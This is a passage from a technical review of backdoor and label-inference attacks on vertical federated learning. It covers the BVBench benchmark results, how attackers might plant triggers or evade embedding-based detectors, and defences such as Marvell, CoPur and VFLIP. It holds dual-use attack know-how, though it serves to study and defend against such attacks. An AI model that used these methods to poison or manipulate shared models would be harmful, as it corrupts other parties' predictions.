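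| Nobody screens the exchanged values | Large triggers, amplified embeddings | Label inference by a party that follows the protocol |

The layers of a trained top model make the returned gradients harder for an attacker to interpret, but they can also learn to respond to the attacker's trigger.

Alignment matters because an attacker acts on its own records. If the system links the lending platform's customer 7 to somebody else's row, the returned gradient reveals that person's label, and a trigger changes that person's prediction. Attack studies rarely test the effect of such mismatches. Wu, Hou and He (2023), in *VertiBench*, a set of test data and tools, note that most vertical learning algorithms assume exact matching, and they make the same assumption while acknowledging that it may be false. *Deep Latent Variable Model based Vertical Federated Learning with Flexible Alignment* (2025)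 criticises existing methods for often assuming few parties and fully aligned data.

### One setup for nine attacks

Networks, data and training settings usually differ between attack studies, so their success rates are hard to compare. In the attack papers that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, the top models had one to four layers, and the learning rates differed by a factor of up to 100.

BVBench, a benchmark, runs nine backdoor attacks in one setup. Every model has a two-layer top model and trains for 50 passes through the data with the same optimiser and learning rate. The passive parties supply all of the top model's input, so an attacker in a two-party system controls half of it.

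Zhao and colleagues run each attack with the settings from its original paper where possible. If a paper gives different settings for different datasets, they use the ones for CIFAR-10, and they also tune any missing settings on CIFAR-10. An attacker who adapted the method to sensor data might do better. They also had to reimplement some attacks without the original code, so weak results may partly reflect implementation differences.

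CIFAR-10 is the usual benchmark in this field, but its photos have no natural division between parties. BVBench adds five datasets with more natural splits.

| Dataset | What the parties hold | Passive parties | Classes | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Images of one place from different satellite visits | 16 | 4 | 3,927 |
| KUHAR | Motion readings from smartphones | 2 | 18 | 20,750 |
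| PTB-XL | Heart recordings and tabular data | 3 | 5 | 16,244 |
| Vehicle | Sensor readings of passing vehicles | 2 | 3 | 78,823 |
| NUS-WIDE | Different descriptions of the same web photos | 5 | 2 | 269,648 |

### Which sensors supply the data

KUHAR's features come from a smartphone's accelerometer and gyroscope, which Nahid, Sikder and Rafi (2021) used in *KU-HAR* to record 90 people doing 18 activities. BVBench takes its version of the dataset from *MARS-VFL*, another benchmark, and lists two parties without stating which sensor each one holds. The obvious division is one sensor per party, and *FedMultimodal* (2023) treats the two sensors as separate kinds of data.

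The Vehicle data come from a distributed sensor network that Marco Duarte and Yu Hen Hu described in 2004. Half of the 100 features come from acoustic sensors and half from seismic sensors, which measure ground vibrations.

These splits follow real differences between sensors, but not necessarily between owners. An accelerometer and a gyroscope in the same phone belong to the same person. In Satellite, *VertiBench* treats images from 16 visits to a place as belonging to 16 organisations, although they all come from the European Sentinel-2 programme. The five parties in NUS-WIDE hold colour, edge and texture features that one company could compute from a single photo.

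The natural splits are still more realistic than half-photos in how features correlate across parties. VertiBench finds that parties in real datasets tend to have weakly correlated features, whereas an arbitrary division usually gives the parties strongly correlated ones. A vehicle's sound, for example, may reveal much less about the vibrations it causes than the left half of a photo reveals about the right half. An active party that checks one party's embeddings against another's would therefore have less correlation to rely on.

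### Success rates compared with chance

Unlike the usual success rate, BVBench's includes samples that already belong to the target class. It also gives every class equal weight. With $C$ classes, an attack that has no effect scores $1/C$ on average over all possible targets, because the model still assigns each sample to exactly one class.

The next table gives each attack's success rate in per cent. The second column shows what each attack uses to find more samples of its target class. "BadVFL (one sample)" is the attack by Xuan and colleagues, and "BadVFL (source class)" is the other attack with that name. LFBA is the label-free attack by Shen and colleagues.

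| Attack | Infers labels from | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackSplitVFL | Does not infer | 88.0 | 100.0 | 72.1 | 98.8 | 87.6 | 82.0 |
| LMP | Does not infer | 92.0 | 69.4 | 36.4 | 58.3 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| PMP | Does not infer | 49.6 | 29.8 | 42.5 | 32.9 | 90.6 | 94.3 |
| Hijack | Embeddings | 64.1 | 38.9 | 7.8 | 28.8 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
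| LFBA | Gradients | 26.3 | 21.1 | 7.9 | 78.4 | 95.1 | 98.4 |
| BadVFL (one sample) | Gradients | 57.2 | 26.2 | 6.8 | 73.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 |
| BAEVFL | Embeddings | 68.1 | 27.5 | 5.6 | 27.9 | 33.3 | 70.0 |
| BadVFL (source class) | Embeddings | 15.5 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 20.4 | 36.6 | 49.9 |
| VILLAIN | Gradients | 10.0 | 15.1 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 40.9 | 55.3 |
| *No effect* | | *10.0* | *25.0* | *5.6* | *20.0* | *33.3* | *50.0* |

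To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, one can calculate how much of the gap between chance and complete success an attack closes. If $A$ is the success rate, this share is

$$\frac{A - 1/C}{1 - 1/C}$$

BackSplitVFL closes 70% of the gap on KUHAR and 64% on NUS-WIDE, although its raw score is ten points higher on NUS-WIDE. LFBA closes 93% on Vehicle but only 2% on KUHAR, so chance explains little of the difference between its results on these two sensor datasets.

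On KUHAR, six of the nine attacks score below 8%, which is little or no better than chance. On Vehicle, six score above 87%, far above chance. The three attacks that work on KUHAR all start with known samples of the target class and infer no further labels, while the six that fail all have to infer some. The trigger's position doesn't explain the difference, because VILLAIN and Hijack also put their triggers in the embeddings.

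Finding one class among 18 is harder than finding one among three. KUHAR also has about 1,150 samples per class on average, compared with about 26,000 in Vehicle, so the attacker has fewer target samples to find and mark. BVBench does not separate these two causes. Merging KUHAR's activities into three groups would help show whether the number of classes protects the system.

The results differ sharply from those of some original studies. Xuan and colleagues reported 95% on CIFAR-10 for an attack that scores 57% here, and VILLAIN has no measurable effect on the same photos. Zhao and colleagues attribute such gaps to the common setup, in which no attack runs with the networks and training settings its developers chose.

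BVBench's measure also puts the second BadVFL attack at a disadvantage, because that attack is designed to make the model misclassify samples from a single source class. In its original test, it made the model classify 85% of aeroplanes as cars. An attack that succeeded on 85% of one class and didn't affect the others would score only about 18% in BVBench, close to the 15.5% in the table. However, the attack did fail on NUS-WIDE, where only one source class is possible and it scored no better than chance.

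### Failed backdoors that damage the model

All nine attacks left the model's main task accuracy almost unchanged on Vehicle and NUS-WIDE, but several lowered it substantially on KUHAR. Zhao and colleagues measured this accuracy with the F1 score, averaged over the classes. The KUHAR model scored 62.9% without an attack, about 40% after each of four attacks, and 12.4% after VILLAIN.

A party that used one of these methods on an activity monitor might make the monitor useless without ever getting it to output the chosen answer. The lost accuracy would also make the attack easier to notice.

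The size of this damage is uncertain because the nine F1 scores for KUHAR average 46.4%, but the paper's comparison of defences lists an average over all attacks of 62.8% for undefended models. The success rates in the two comparisons agree.

VILLAIN's success rate of 0.04% on KUHAR is well below chance. The trigger must have pushed nearly all target-class samples into other classes, because an ineffective trigger would have left many of them classified as the target class.

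### Timing, more parties and several attackers

Whether a backdoor works may depend on when training stops. BAEVFL's success rate on the Vehicle dataset fell from 100% to 0% after one more pass through the data and was back at 100% two passes later. The rate also changed with the random seed, which sets the model's initial weights and other random choices.

A trigger with no effect would score about 33% on Vehicle, not 0%. The swings therefore suggest that the trigger strongly affected the model throughout, but sometimes pushed samples into the wrong class. This would also fit BAEVFL's average of exactly 33.3%. An attacker who could observe the finished system's decisions might be able to use such a trigger, even if they had intended a different class.

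Zhao and colleagues used Satellite to vary the number of parties from 2 to 16. The attacker controls 50% of the top model's input with two parties and 6.25% with 16. At every number of parties, attacks that put the trigger in the embedding tended to do better than attacks on the raw features, probably because a trigger in the features has to pass through the bottom model, which can weaken it.

In the main Satellite results, which are for 16 parties, BackSplitVFL succeeded every time and LMP 69% of the time, while all four attacks with triggers in the features scored at most three points above chance. One party in 16 can therefore control predictions, at least if it already knows some target samples. Satellite may be an easy case, because all 16 parties have similar images. In VertiBench's tests, each party alone reached an accuracy of 71% to 74%, and joint training raised this to 81%.

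BVBench does not test very large groups. VertiBench shows that the standard split network can train with up to 2,048 parties without a significant loss of accuracy on two datasets. With that many parties, each has only about two features on one of the datasets. The Satellite result does not show that a party with so few features could control a prediction.

In tests on NUS-WIDE, two attackers with the same target class succeeded considerably more often than one attacker alone, but attackers with different targets interfered with each other and did worse. A hacker who takes over several sensors can give them all the same target, while two companies that cheat independently may want different results.

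### Effective attacks are easy to detect

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the active party could recognise triggered embeddings. Their measure uses the largest absolute value in an embedding, $r$. Let $F(r)$ be the share of that party's training embeddings whose largest value is no greater than $r$. The stealthiness score is

$$S = \min\big(1, \; 2(1 - F(r))\big)$$

An embedding in the middle of the usual range scores 1, and one whose largest value exceeds those of 99.5% of the training embeddings scores 0.01.

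This score separated triggered embeddings from clean ones with an AUC close to 1 when an attack worked well, but only about 0.6 to 0.7 when the success rate was below 20%. Effective attacks therefore tended to be easy to detect. Even BackSplitVFL's triggers were detectable, although it keeps them within the largest values found in clean embeddings. That limit is too loose because clean embeddings rarely contain values that large.

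The active party can calculate the score separately for each class, which requires labels, or across all samples together. The AUCs from the two versions had a correlation of 0.98, so the method could also work during prediction, when the labels are unknown.

A detector with an AUC near 1 can still raise too many false alarms to be practical. Suppose one request in 1,000 contains a trigger, and the active party flags every triggered embedding and the most unusual 1% of honest ones. It would get about ten false alarms for each attack. Sensors that sometimes get stuck at their highest reading would add more.

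None of the nine attacks was designed to evade this score. An attacker has all of its own embeddings, so it could keep the trigger's largest value within the normal range, though this might make the attack less successful. Replayed embeddings would also pass, but the large universal adversarial trigger, which BVBench did not include, might be easy to spot.

### Does the attacker have to know the task?

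Zhao and colleagues claim that no existing backdoor attack is feasible under realistic conditions. Their threat model gives the attacker no task-related information, because the active party does not have to explain the task.

Under such a strict definition, the claim is almost certain to be true of targeted attacks, because an attacker who wants loans approved has to know that the system decides on loans. Zhao and colleagues give a reason why passive parties might lack this knowledge, but no evidence from working systems that they lack it.

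A company could often guess the task from its partner's business. A lending platform that contributes to an evaluation agency's model would expect to help predict credit risk. The platform would normally ask what the agency wants the data for, and EU data protection law requires a specific purpose for using personal data. Even in Zhao and colleagues' example, a maker of wearable devices knows enough to want an insurance application approved.

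3GPP requires each service request in the 5G core to include an Analytics ID, which reveals part of the task. 3GPP's data model defines these IDs as a list of named events, such as SM_CONGESTION, which concerns congestion in managing data sessions. A client cannot tell from the ID how many classes the server uses or where the boundaries between them are.

An attacker can also know the task without knowing the labels. Zhao and colleagues require attackers to "identify or infer" target samples and count both as inaccessible knowledge. An attacker who infers labels from gradients does not need them disclosed, although most of these methods still start from at least one known sample.

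The accuracy of inferred labels can decide whether an attack succeeds. LFBA's success rate on Vehicle could fall by more than 25% when researchers made its labels 20% less accurate. But LFBA failed on Satellite even with the true labels, and it reached a 78% success rate on PTB-XL despite inferring labels poorly.

BackSplitVFL, an attack that uses known target samples, scored between 72% and 100% on the five natural datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's conclusion that no attack is consistently strong. On Satellite, however, it lowered the model's F1 score by 9.5 points, and the active party could probably have detected it. The benchmark therefore gives good reason to doubt that such attacks would go unnoticed, but it does not show that they would fail.

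A dishonest lender may well have the labels it needs. It knows which of its customers repaid earlier loans, and many of those who did probably belong to the same class in the agency's data. A few wrong labels might not matter, but BVBench does not test BackSplitVFL with imperfect labels.

The universal adversarial attack by Chen and colleagues, which was not among the nine, weakens the claim further. It needs no labels, only the knowledge that one of two classes is rarer. Using that knowledge breaks the strict rule against knowing anything about the task, but a lending platform would normally know that most borrowers repay. The attack was tested only on loan records, which doesn't show that label-free attacks work more generally. Of BVBench's five natural datasets, only NUS-WIDE has the two classes the attack requires.

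Zhao and colleagues themselves outline how an attacker might manage without knowing the task.

1. It sorts training samples into groups that probably share a label.
2. It plants a different trigger for each group.
3. After the system goes into service, it sends each trigger and observes the response to learn which class the trigger produces.

The last step requires feedback, although the paper assumes that passive parties cannot see the top model's output. Real decisions can provide that feedback. For example, a lending platform will find out which of its applicants got a loan, even if it never sees the predicted probability.

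Planting several triggers at once is difficult. When BackSplitVFL planted one for each of Satellite's four classes, the trigger for the most common class always worked and the other three never did. This would hinder a party that wanted full control, but a dishonest lender wants the most common result in credit scoring, that the applicant will repay.

### Which assumptions hold in practice

The table gives a judgement for each setting, assuming the parties do not use encryption that hides values from their recipients. In all three settings, the system's designers choose whether the top model has trained layers.

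| Assumption | Companies | Sensor networks | 5G core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable values for each sample | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Knowledge of the task | Usually | Usually | At least the kind of analysis |
| Some known labels | Often | If the attacker can watch or stage events | Sometimes |
| A large share of the features | Likely with two or three parties | Unlikely for one sensor among many | Depends on the number of clients |
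| Presence in training and prediction | Usually | Unreliable | The server can leave a client out |
| Stable alignment | With good shared IDs | With accurate clocks | Likely, with matched IDs and time windows |
| No screening of values | Depends on the active party | Depends on the server | The rules require none |

Companies come closest to meeting all the conditions. A typical project has few parties, each with a substantial share of the features, and a contract that keeps them involved during prediction. Their employees can often guess the task and may know some labels. The main doubts are whether the companies can align their records, since many lack exact shared IDs, and whether a known partner would risk its contract by attacking. There is also little practical experience to draw on, because real-world deployment remains limited, according to *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*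 (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025), co-written by a researcher from the Chinese bank WeBank.

In a sensor network, a single hacked device is a weaker attacker because it may hold very few of the features, miss messages and have a clock that drifts out of sync with the others. But a hacker can take over several devices of the same type and direct them at the same target. Labels may also be easier to obtain than in finance. For example, an attacker who walks past a compromised sensor at noon knows that the correct label for that moment is "walking". BVBench's results don't show that sensor networks are generally safe, since most attacks failed on one sensor dataset and succeeded on the other.

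The 5G core has clear rules on identity and timing, which help both honest and dishonest clients. An outside company may also know some of the labels. For example, a video platform can tell when its own streams stall, which is a strong hint about the quality the operator wants to predict.

A client may not take part in every prediction. 3GPP's *Parameters for vertical federated learning inference procedure* (2025), a change request from Nokia, describes a server that can select only some of the trained clients, or none. The choice can depend on the model's accuracy and on each client's contribution to training and current status. If a client is unavailable, the server can use another one that took part in training, or start new training with a replacement. An operator that suspects a client could use the same options to exclude it, which should be easier than rebuilding the whole system.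 A client with valuable features is still likely to be selected, even if it has planted a trigger.

When an outside company is the server, the same document allows one of the operator's NWDAFs to collect the training results of several others and send the company a single combined result. The company then can't read each NWDAF's embedding, although the NWDAF that combines them can.

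## Defences that disturb or screen the exchanged values

The active party computes every gradient it returns and receives every embedding, so it can defend itself using both. It can add noise to the gradients so that they reveal less about the labels, and it can check or repair embeddings before the top model uses them. These defences don't require the passive parties to cooperate, but the passive parties gain no privacy from them, because a curious active party still receives every embedding.

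### Equal noise and max-norm noise

The simplest defence adds noise of the same strength to every gradient. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the active party replaces a gradient $g$ of $d$ numbers with

$$\tilde{g} = g + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, \; \tfrac{t}{d} \|g_{\max}\|^2 I\right)$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the longest gradient in the batch and $t$ sets the strength. The noise averages zero, so the bottom models still move in the right direction on average.

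Equal noise spreads over all $d$ directions, while the label information lies mostly along one line. In the skin cancer test, the embeddings had 1,600 numbers. With $t = 20$, the noise is about 4.5 times as long as the longest gradient, but its standard deviation along any one line is only 11% of that gradient's length. This explains why the direction attack still had an AUC above 0.9 on the skin images at higher settings.

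Max-norm noise acts only along each gradient's own line:

$$\tilde{g} = (1 + \sigma \xi) \, g, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\|g_{\max}\|^2}{\|g\|^2} - 1}$$

Here $\xi$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The formula gives every gradient in the batch the same average squared length. In the earlier lending example, the gradient lengths were 0.05 for all borrowers who repaid and 0.95 for all defaulters, so $\sigma$ is about 19 for those who repaid. The noise reverses their gradients about 48% of the time, so an attacker can no longer separate the classes by direction alone.

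However, the method adds no noise to the longest gradient. In this simplified case, every defaulter's gradient arrives unchanged, and an attacker could find them all by looking for a length of exactly 0.95. Real gradients vary more, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that unknown attacks might break the method. The method also has no setting for adjusting the balance between privacy and accuracy.

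### Marvell

Marvell, the main defence that Li and colleagues propose, shapes the noise so that the gradients of the two classes look alike. It chooses separate noise for positive and negative samples by solving

$$\min_{\Sigma_1, \Sigma_0} \; \mathrm{KL}(\tilde{P}_1 \| \tilde{P}_0) + \mathrm{KL}(\tilde{P}_0 \| \tilde{P}_1)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad p \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_1) + (1 - p) \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_0) \le s \|\Delta g\|^2$$

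$\tilde{P}_1$ and $\tilde{P}_0$ are the distributions of noisy gradients in the two classes, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much they differ. $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$ describe the noise, $p$ is the share of positive samples, and $\Delta g$ is the difference between the classes' average gradients. The second line limits the total noise using $s$, which the active party can adjust.

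To make the problem solvable, Marvell treats each class's gradients as normally distributed. The best noise then has one strength along $\Delta g$ and another in all other directions, which leaves only four numbers to find.

Li and colleagues prove that if the two divergences add up to at most $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon < 4$, no way of scoring a gradient can have an AUC above

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon}}{2} - \frac{\epsilon}{8}$$

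If the two classes' gradients are single numbers 1 apart and Marvell adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to both, the divergences add up to 0.25, so the limit is 0.72. The best possible attack would reach 0.64.

On the skin images, Marvell with $s = 4$ reduced the AUC of both the length and direction attacks to about 0.5. For the same model quality, it almost always leaked less than equal noise did. Max-norm noise matched Marvell and sometimes did better.

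The limit applies to a single noisy gradient, but a passive party receives a new one for the same sample in every pass through the data. If the true gradients stayed the same, averaging 100 noisy ones would reduce the noise in the example from 2 to 0.2, and an attack would separate the classes almost perfectly. Real gradients change during training, which makes averaging less effective. Li and colleagues do not establish how much an attacker could gain from old gradients.

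Marvell also works only for two-class problems. Noise does not rule out label inference, because a passive party can cluster its embeddings instead of its gradients. According to Liu and colleagues, moving the cut layer forward makes noise and several other defences more effective against such attacks, but may expose more of the private features.

### Repairing embeddings with CoPur

*CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, to learn which embeddings normally occur together. The method is designed for sensors that all belong to the server's owner, such as the phone and watch whose data a music app uses to detect whether someone is running. It assumes that training is free of attacks and that an attacker takes over some of the sensors later.

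The server trains the autoencoder on clean embeddings, and trains its prediction model on the autoencoder's output. When it later receives embeddings $h_i$ from a set of parties $\Omega$, it looks for a plausible replacement $l$:

$$\min_l \sum_{i \in \Omega} \|h_i - l_i\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \big\| [D(E(l)) - l]_i \big\| \le \delta$$

$E$ and $D$ are the autoencoder's encoder and decoder. The constraint keeps $l$ close to combinations of embeddings that the autoencoder can reconstruct, and the first sum keeps it close to the received embeddings. Because the distances are not squared, replacing one embedding completely can add less to that sum than adjusting all of them.

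Suppose three sensors always measure the same number, and the server receives 1, 1 and 50. Any plausible replacement consists of three equal numbers. Replacing all three values with 1 requires a total change of 49, while replacing them with their average, 17.3, requires about 65, so CoPur uses 1. With only two sensors, reporting 1 and 50, choosing either value requires a change of 49, and the server can't tell which sensor is wrong.

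CoPur therefore does for related embeddings what a median does for directly comparable numbers. In the best case, where every party has the same information, it can correct errors from just under half of the parties, but it can correct fewer when their information overlaps less. *RIP*, a paper on a related defence, adds that harmful changes may survive if they stay close to the combinations the autoencoder has learned.

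### How VFLIP votes

*VFLIP* allows for an attacker who was already present during training. It works as follows.

1. After joint training, the active party collects all the embeddings from the last pass. It trains an autoencoder to predict one party's embedding from another's, or from all the others together.
2. When a new sample arrives, the autoencoder uses each party's embedding on its own to predict every other party's.
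3. If the distance between party $i$'s actual embedding and the one predicted from party $j$ exceeds $\mu_i + \rho \sigma_i$, this counts as a vote against party $i$. Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the average and standard deviation of such distances in the training data, and $\rho$ is usually 2.
4. The active party removes any embedding with more than $N/2$ votes, where $N$ is the number of parties.
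5. The autoencoder rebuilds everyone's embeddings from those that remain, and the top model uses the rebuilt versions.

A backdoor attacker who adds triggers to the training data normally puts them only on samples of the target class. The autoencoder therefore learns to associate the trigger with good borrowers' bank data. When the lending platform later adds the trigger to a bad applicant's record, the bank's embedding doesn't match this pattern.

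The paper tests this with four parties, one of which is an attacker. The next table shows the results against VILLAIN when the attacker knows the labels of its training samples. DP-SGD is a standard privacy method that clips gradients and adds noise to them.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | With DP-SGD | With VFLIP | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy with VFLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 64.1% | 2.8% | 75.5% | 73.9% |
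| Imagenette (photos) | 97.4% | 89.3% | 1.9% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| NUS-WIDE | 100.0% | 96.8% | 6.3% | 82.4% | 80.5% |
| Bank marketing | 100.0% | 55.9% | 9.4% | 93.7% | 90.9% |

VFLIP also worked against three cooperating attackers among eight parties, keeping attack success rates below 18%. An attacker who knows of the defence can add the trigger to other classes in the last pass, so that the autoencoder learns to treat it as normal. This helped only slightly against VFLIP, and it weakened the backdoor because the trigger was no longer tied to a single class.

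The voting rule works poorly when there are few parties. With four parties, an embedding is removed only if it receives all three possible votes. With two, it can receive only one vote, but removal requires more than one, so the rule as written never removes anything. The autoencoder still rebuilds both embeddings, which may weaken a trigger or damage an honest party's data.

### The universal adversarial attack under four defences

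Chen and colleagues tested their universal adversarial attack against CoPur and three kinds of gradient noise. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of target-class samples that the model still classifies correctly when they carry the trigger, both as percentages.

| Dataset and target | Clean model, no trigger | Attack, no defence | Equal noise | Max-norm | Marvell | CoPur |
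|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub, repays | 32.2 / 100 | 99.5 / 100 | 72.8 / 100 | 12.6 / 57.4 | 45.4 / 75.1 | 97.4 / 100 |
| LendingClub, defaults | 0.04 / 67.9 | 99.3 / 100 | 55.6 / 92.5 | 26.5 / 81.6 | 0.04 / 47.1 | 100 / 100 |
| Zhongyuan, repays | 66.4 / 93.6 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 42.8 / 72.4 | 76.1 / 94.4 | 96.9 / 98.6 |
| Zhongyuan, defaults | 6.5 / 33.6 | 89.7 / 99.2 | 35.8 / 66.5 | 45.4 / 78.3 | 28.8 / 59.7 | 86.1 / 96.9 |

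Marvell's best result is on LendingClub with default as the target, where it cut the attack's success rate to 0.04%, the same as for a clean model. But the trigger, which was meant to make good borrowers look like defaulters, led the model to mistake more defaulters for good borrowers. The model recognised only 47% of the defaulters who carried the trigger, compared with 68% without an attack.

Max-norm noise had the opposite effect on LendingClub when the target was repayment. The model accepted only 12.6% of the defaulters who carried the trigger, fewer than without an attack, but it also rejected 43% of the good borrowers who carried it.

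In both cases the trigger still changed many predictions, but in the wrong direction for the attacker. Noise can corrupt both the attack's choice of samples and the direction in which it adjusts the trigger, but it does not change the size of each adjustment. A lending platform that learns which of its applicants got loans might notice that its trigger has the opposite effect and try reversing it, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

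The results also varied widely between runs. Marvell's average of 45.4% has a standard deviation of 31.5 points, so the attack probably failed in some runs and did well in others. The noise had almost no effect on the models' AUC for clean records, so adding it as a precaution does little harm here, even though its protection is unreliable.

CoPur barely reduced the attack's success, and on Zhongyuan it lowered the AUC for clean records from 0.86 to about 0.80. These tests had only two parties, too few for CoPur's guarantee to cover even one corrupted party. The attack also took place during training, which CoPur assumes is safe. The result is therefore weak evidence of how CoPur would perform in a network of many overlapping sensors.

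Nobody seems to have tested VFLIP against the universal attack. An attacker who poisoned during the last pass would put the trigger on every record that VFLIP's autoencoder learns from, so the autoencoder might treat the trigger as normal.

### Defences in BVBench

Zhao and colleagues ran eight defences against the nine attacks in their benchmark. Four are specific to vertical learning. Besides VFLIP, these are:

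- VFLMonitor, which looks at the $k$ classes that each party's embedding makes most likely. A party should stand out if its classes clash with everyone else's.
- GBD, which looks for signs of a backdoor in the embeddings at prediction time.
- UBD, the 2025 defence by Chen, Xiang and colleagues, which retrains the top model to weaken a backdoor. It assumes that the attacker has only one target class.

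The other four are general techniques: gradient noise; gradient pruning, which withholds part of each gradient; embedding normalisation, which rescales embeddings to a common size; and embedding dropout, which blanks out some of an embedding's numbers at random.

The table shows the results in per cent for the two sensor datasets, averaged over all attacks and target classes. "Clean" is the benchmark's main task accuracy, and "recovery" measures how well the model classifies samples that carry a trigger. Both are F1 scores averaged over the classes.

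| Defence | KUHAR, clean | KUHAR, attack success | KUHAR, recovery | Vehicle, clean | Vehicle, attack success | Vehicle, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 20.5 | 27.2 | 83.7 | 73.7 | 35.7 |
| VFLIP | 0.3 | 6.2 | 0.3 | 22.4 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| VFLMonitor | 26.2 | 7.1 | 16.2 | 62.5 | 29.0 | 31.8 |
| GBD | 60.0 | 15.2 | 26.0 | 81.1 | 37.6 | 32.1 |
| UBD | 50.6 | 21.5 | 28.5 | 83.1 | 72.1 | 31.6 |
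| Gradient noise | 40.9 | 15.7 | 22.2 | 82.7 | 57.2 | 53.7 |
| Gradient pruning | 58.9 | 20.1 | 27.3 | 84.7 | 67.3 | 39.7 |
| Embedding normalisation | 57.5 | 13.6 | 37.2 | 84.7 | 73.8 | 42.5 |
| Embedding dropout | 27.0 | 17.2 | 17.9 | 84.6 | 75.4 | 42.0 |

VFLIP has the lowest attack success rate on KUHAR, but it reduced main task accuracy from 62.8% to 0.3%. A model that gave every sample the same answer would score about 0.6% if the 18 activities were equally common. That model's average attack success rate would be 5.6%, close to VFLIP's 6.2%. The pattern is even clearer on NUS-WIDE, where VFLIP's attack success rate is exactly 50% for two classes and its F1 score is 41.94% with or without a trigger. VFLIP seems to have stopped the attacks there by making the model useless.

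This is hard to reconcile with the VFLIP paper, where the NUS-WIDE model kept an accuracy of 80.5%. The two studies divided that dataset differently, and BVBench uses settings chosen for CIFAR-10 on all its datasets. VFLIP's autoencoder appears sensitive to how it is trained. In the VFLIP paper's tests on Imagenette, one model's accuracy was 73% when the autoencoder learned both kinds of prediction and 36% when it learned only to predict one embedding from all the others. The weaker correlations between parties in natural splits probably also make the autoencoder's predictions worse.

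VFLMonitor cut the attack success rate on Vehicle from 73.7% to 29.0%, but its recovery score was only 31.8%, lower than the 35.7% without a defence. The model often didn't give the answer the attacker had chosen, but its answer was still wrong. VFLMonitor also depends heavily on $k$, which affects both how many attacks it catches and how many honest samples it flags. An operator would need examples of attacks on its own system to choose $k$ well.

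Zhao and colleagues' results on NUS-WIDE are better than their conclusion, which is that no defence restores correct predictions. VFLMonitor raised the recovery score from 49.4% to 73.2%, close to its clean score of 76.7%. Gradient noise reached 71.6% and embedding normalisation 68.3%. Recovery is easier with two classes, because any sample that isn't given the attacker's chosen wrong label gets the right one.

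Gradient noise also had the best recovery score on Vehicle, but on KUHAR it lowered the model's clean accuracy by 22 points. The right amount of noise depends on the size of the gradients, which differs between tasks.

The KUHAR averages include six attacks that barely work on that dataset even without a defence, so they may hide how well a defence performs against the three that do work. On Satellite, VFLIP reduced the attack success rate to below 10% for three target classes but strengthened attacks targeting the most common class. The defences also gave little protection when several attackers had the same target. BVBench omits some backdoor defences for vertical federated learning, such as the one Hu, Chen and Wang propose in *FILTER*.

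### Where clean reference data could come from

Zhao and colleagues point out that all four specialised defences rely, explicitly or implicitly, on clean reference embeddings. If a dishonest party joined at the start, its embeddings may all be tainted, and the active party can't check them against the raw features.

Early embeddings don't solve the problem, even if no one has tampered with them. The bottom models keep changing during training, so the same reading later produces a different embedding. Reference embeddings have to come from the finished bottom models.

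A company that owns all its sensors can arrange this by reinstalling the devices' software, having someone walk past them and recording the embeddings. An evaluation agency can't do the same with a lending platform's computers. It could ask the platform to process a set of test customers, but a dishonest platform would behave well during the test.

Clean data is easier to get if the attack starts late. In the triggerless attack, for example, every participant sends honest embeddings in the last training pass, which is the situation CoPur was designed for.

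### Sensor noise and drift

Even clean reference data becomes outdated as batteries weaken, microphones collect dust and people replace their phones, which could increase false alarms. VFLIP's threshold is two standard deviations above the average distance. If the distances for honest embeddings follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them exceed this threshold. That share rises to about 16% if sensor drift increases the average distance by one standard deviation, and to 50% if the increase is two standard deviations.

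Voting offers limited protection against these errors. All the votes on a sensor compare predictions with the same drifting embedding, so they tend to go wrong together. Hot weather might also affect three of four sensors similarly, and those three could then outvote the one that still works properly.

CoPur has a similar weakness. *Supplemental Material for CoPur* proves that the repair step leaves clean embeddings unchanged as long as the autoencoder can rebuild them to within $\delta$. Drift can push honest embeddings beyond that limit, and the server may then alter correct data. A larger $\delta$ would tolerate more drift but also more tampering.

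The tests of VFLIP and BVBench used fixed datasets, so they don't show how many false alarms a sensor network would produce after months of use. An operator could regularly retrain the autoencoder on recent embeddings to keep up with drift, but an attacker could then change its embeddings a little at a time until the autoencoder accepted the trigger as normal.

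## Encryption, trusted hardware and audits

With screening, the active party can still read every embedding. Cryptography can hide embeddings and gradients even from their recipients, which goes further than 3GPP's protection of messages in transit. Protected hardware and stored logs are instead used to check that a party ran the agreed computation.

### Adding two numbers without revealing them

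Suppose a bank's data adds 7 points to an applicant's credit score and a lending platform's data adds 5. Each company wants the total without showing anyone its own number. Secure multiparty computation lets several computers calculate with values that none of them can read. A simple version uses two servers and keeps only the last two digits of every number.

1. The bank sends a random number, 62, to server 1 and 45 to server 2. These add up to 107, which ends in 07.
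2. The platform sends 31 to server 1 and 74 to server 2. These add up to 105, which ends in 05.
3. Server 1 adds its two numbers and gets 93. Server 2 gets 119 and keeps 19.
4. The servers publish 93 and 19. The sum is 112, so the total score is 12.

Each server sees only numbers that look random, but two servers that pooled their numbers could recover everything.

Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted values, can produce the same total. The bank encrypts 7 with its own key, the platform adds 5 without being able to read the 7, and the bank decrypts the result. *Exploring New Frontiers in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) defines the property for weighted sums. If $E$ encrypts, $D$ decrypts and the $\alpha_i$ are weights, then

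$$D\left(\sum_i \alpha_i E(x_i)\right) = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

Both methods hide the inputs but not what can be inferred from the output. The bank knows that it contributed 7, so if the total is 12, it can work out that the platform contributed 5. With a third contributor, the bank would learn only the sum of the other two numbers.

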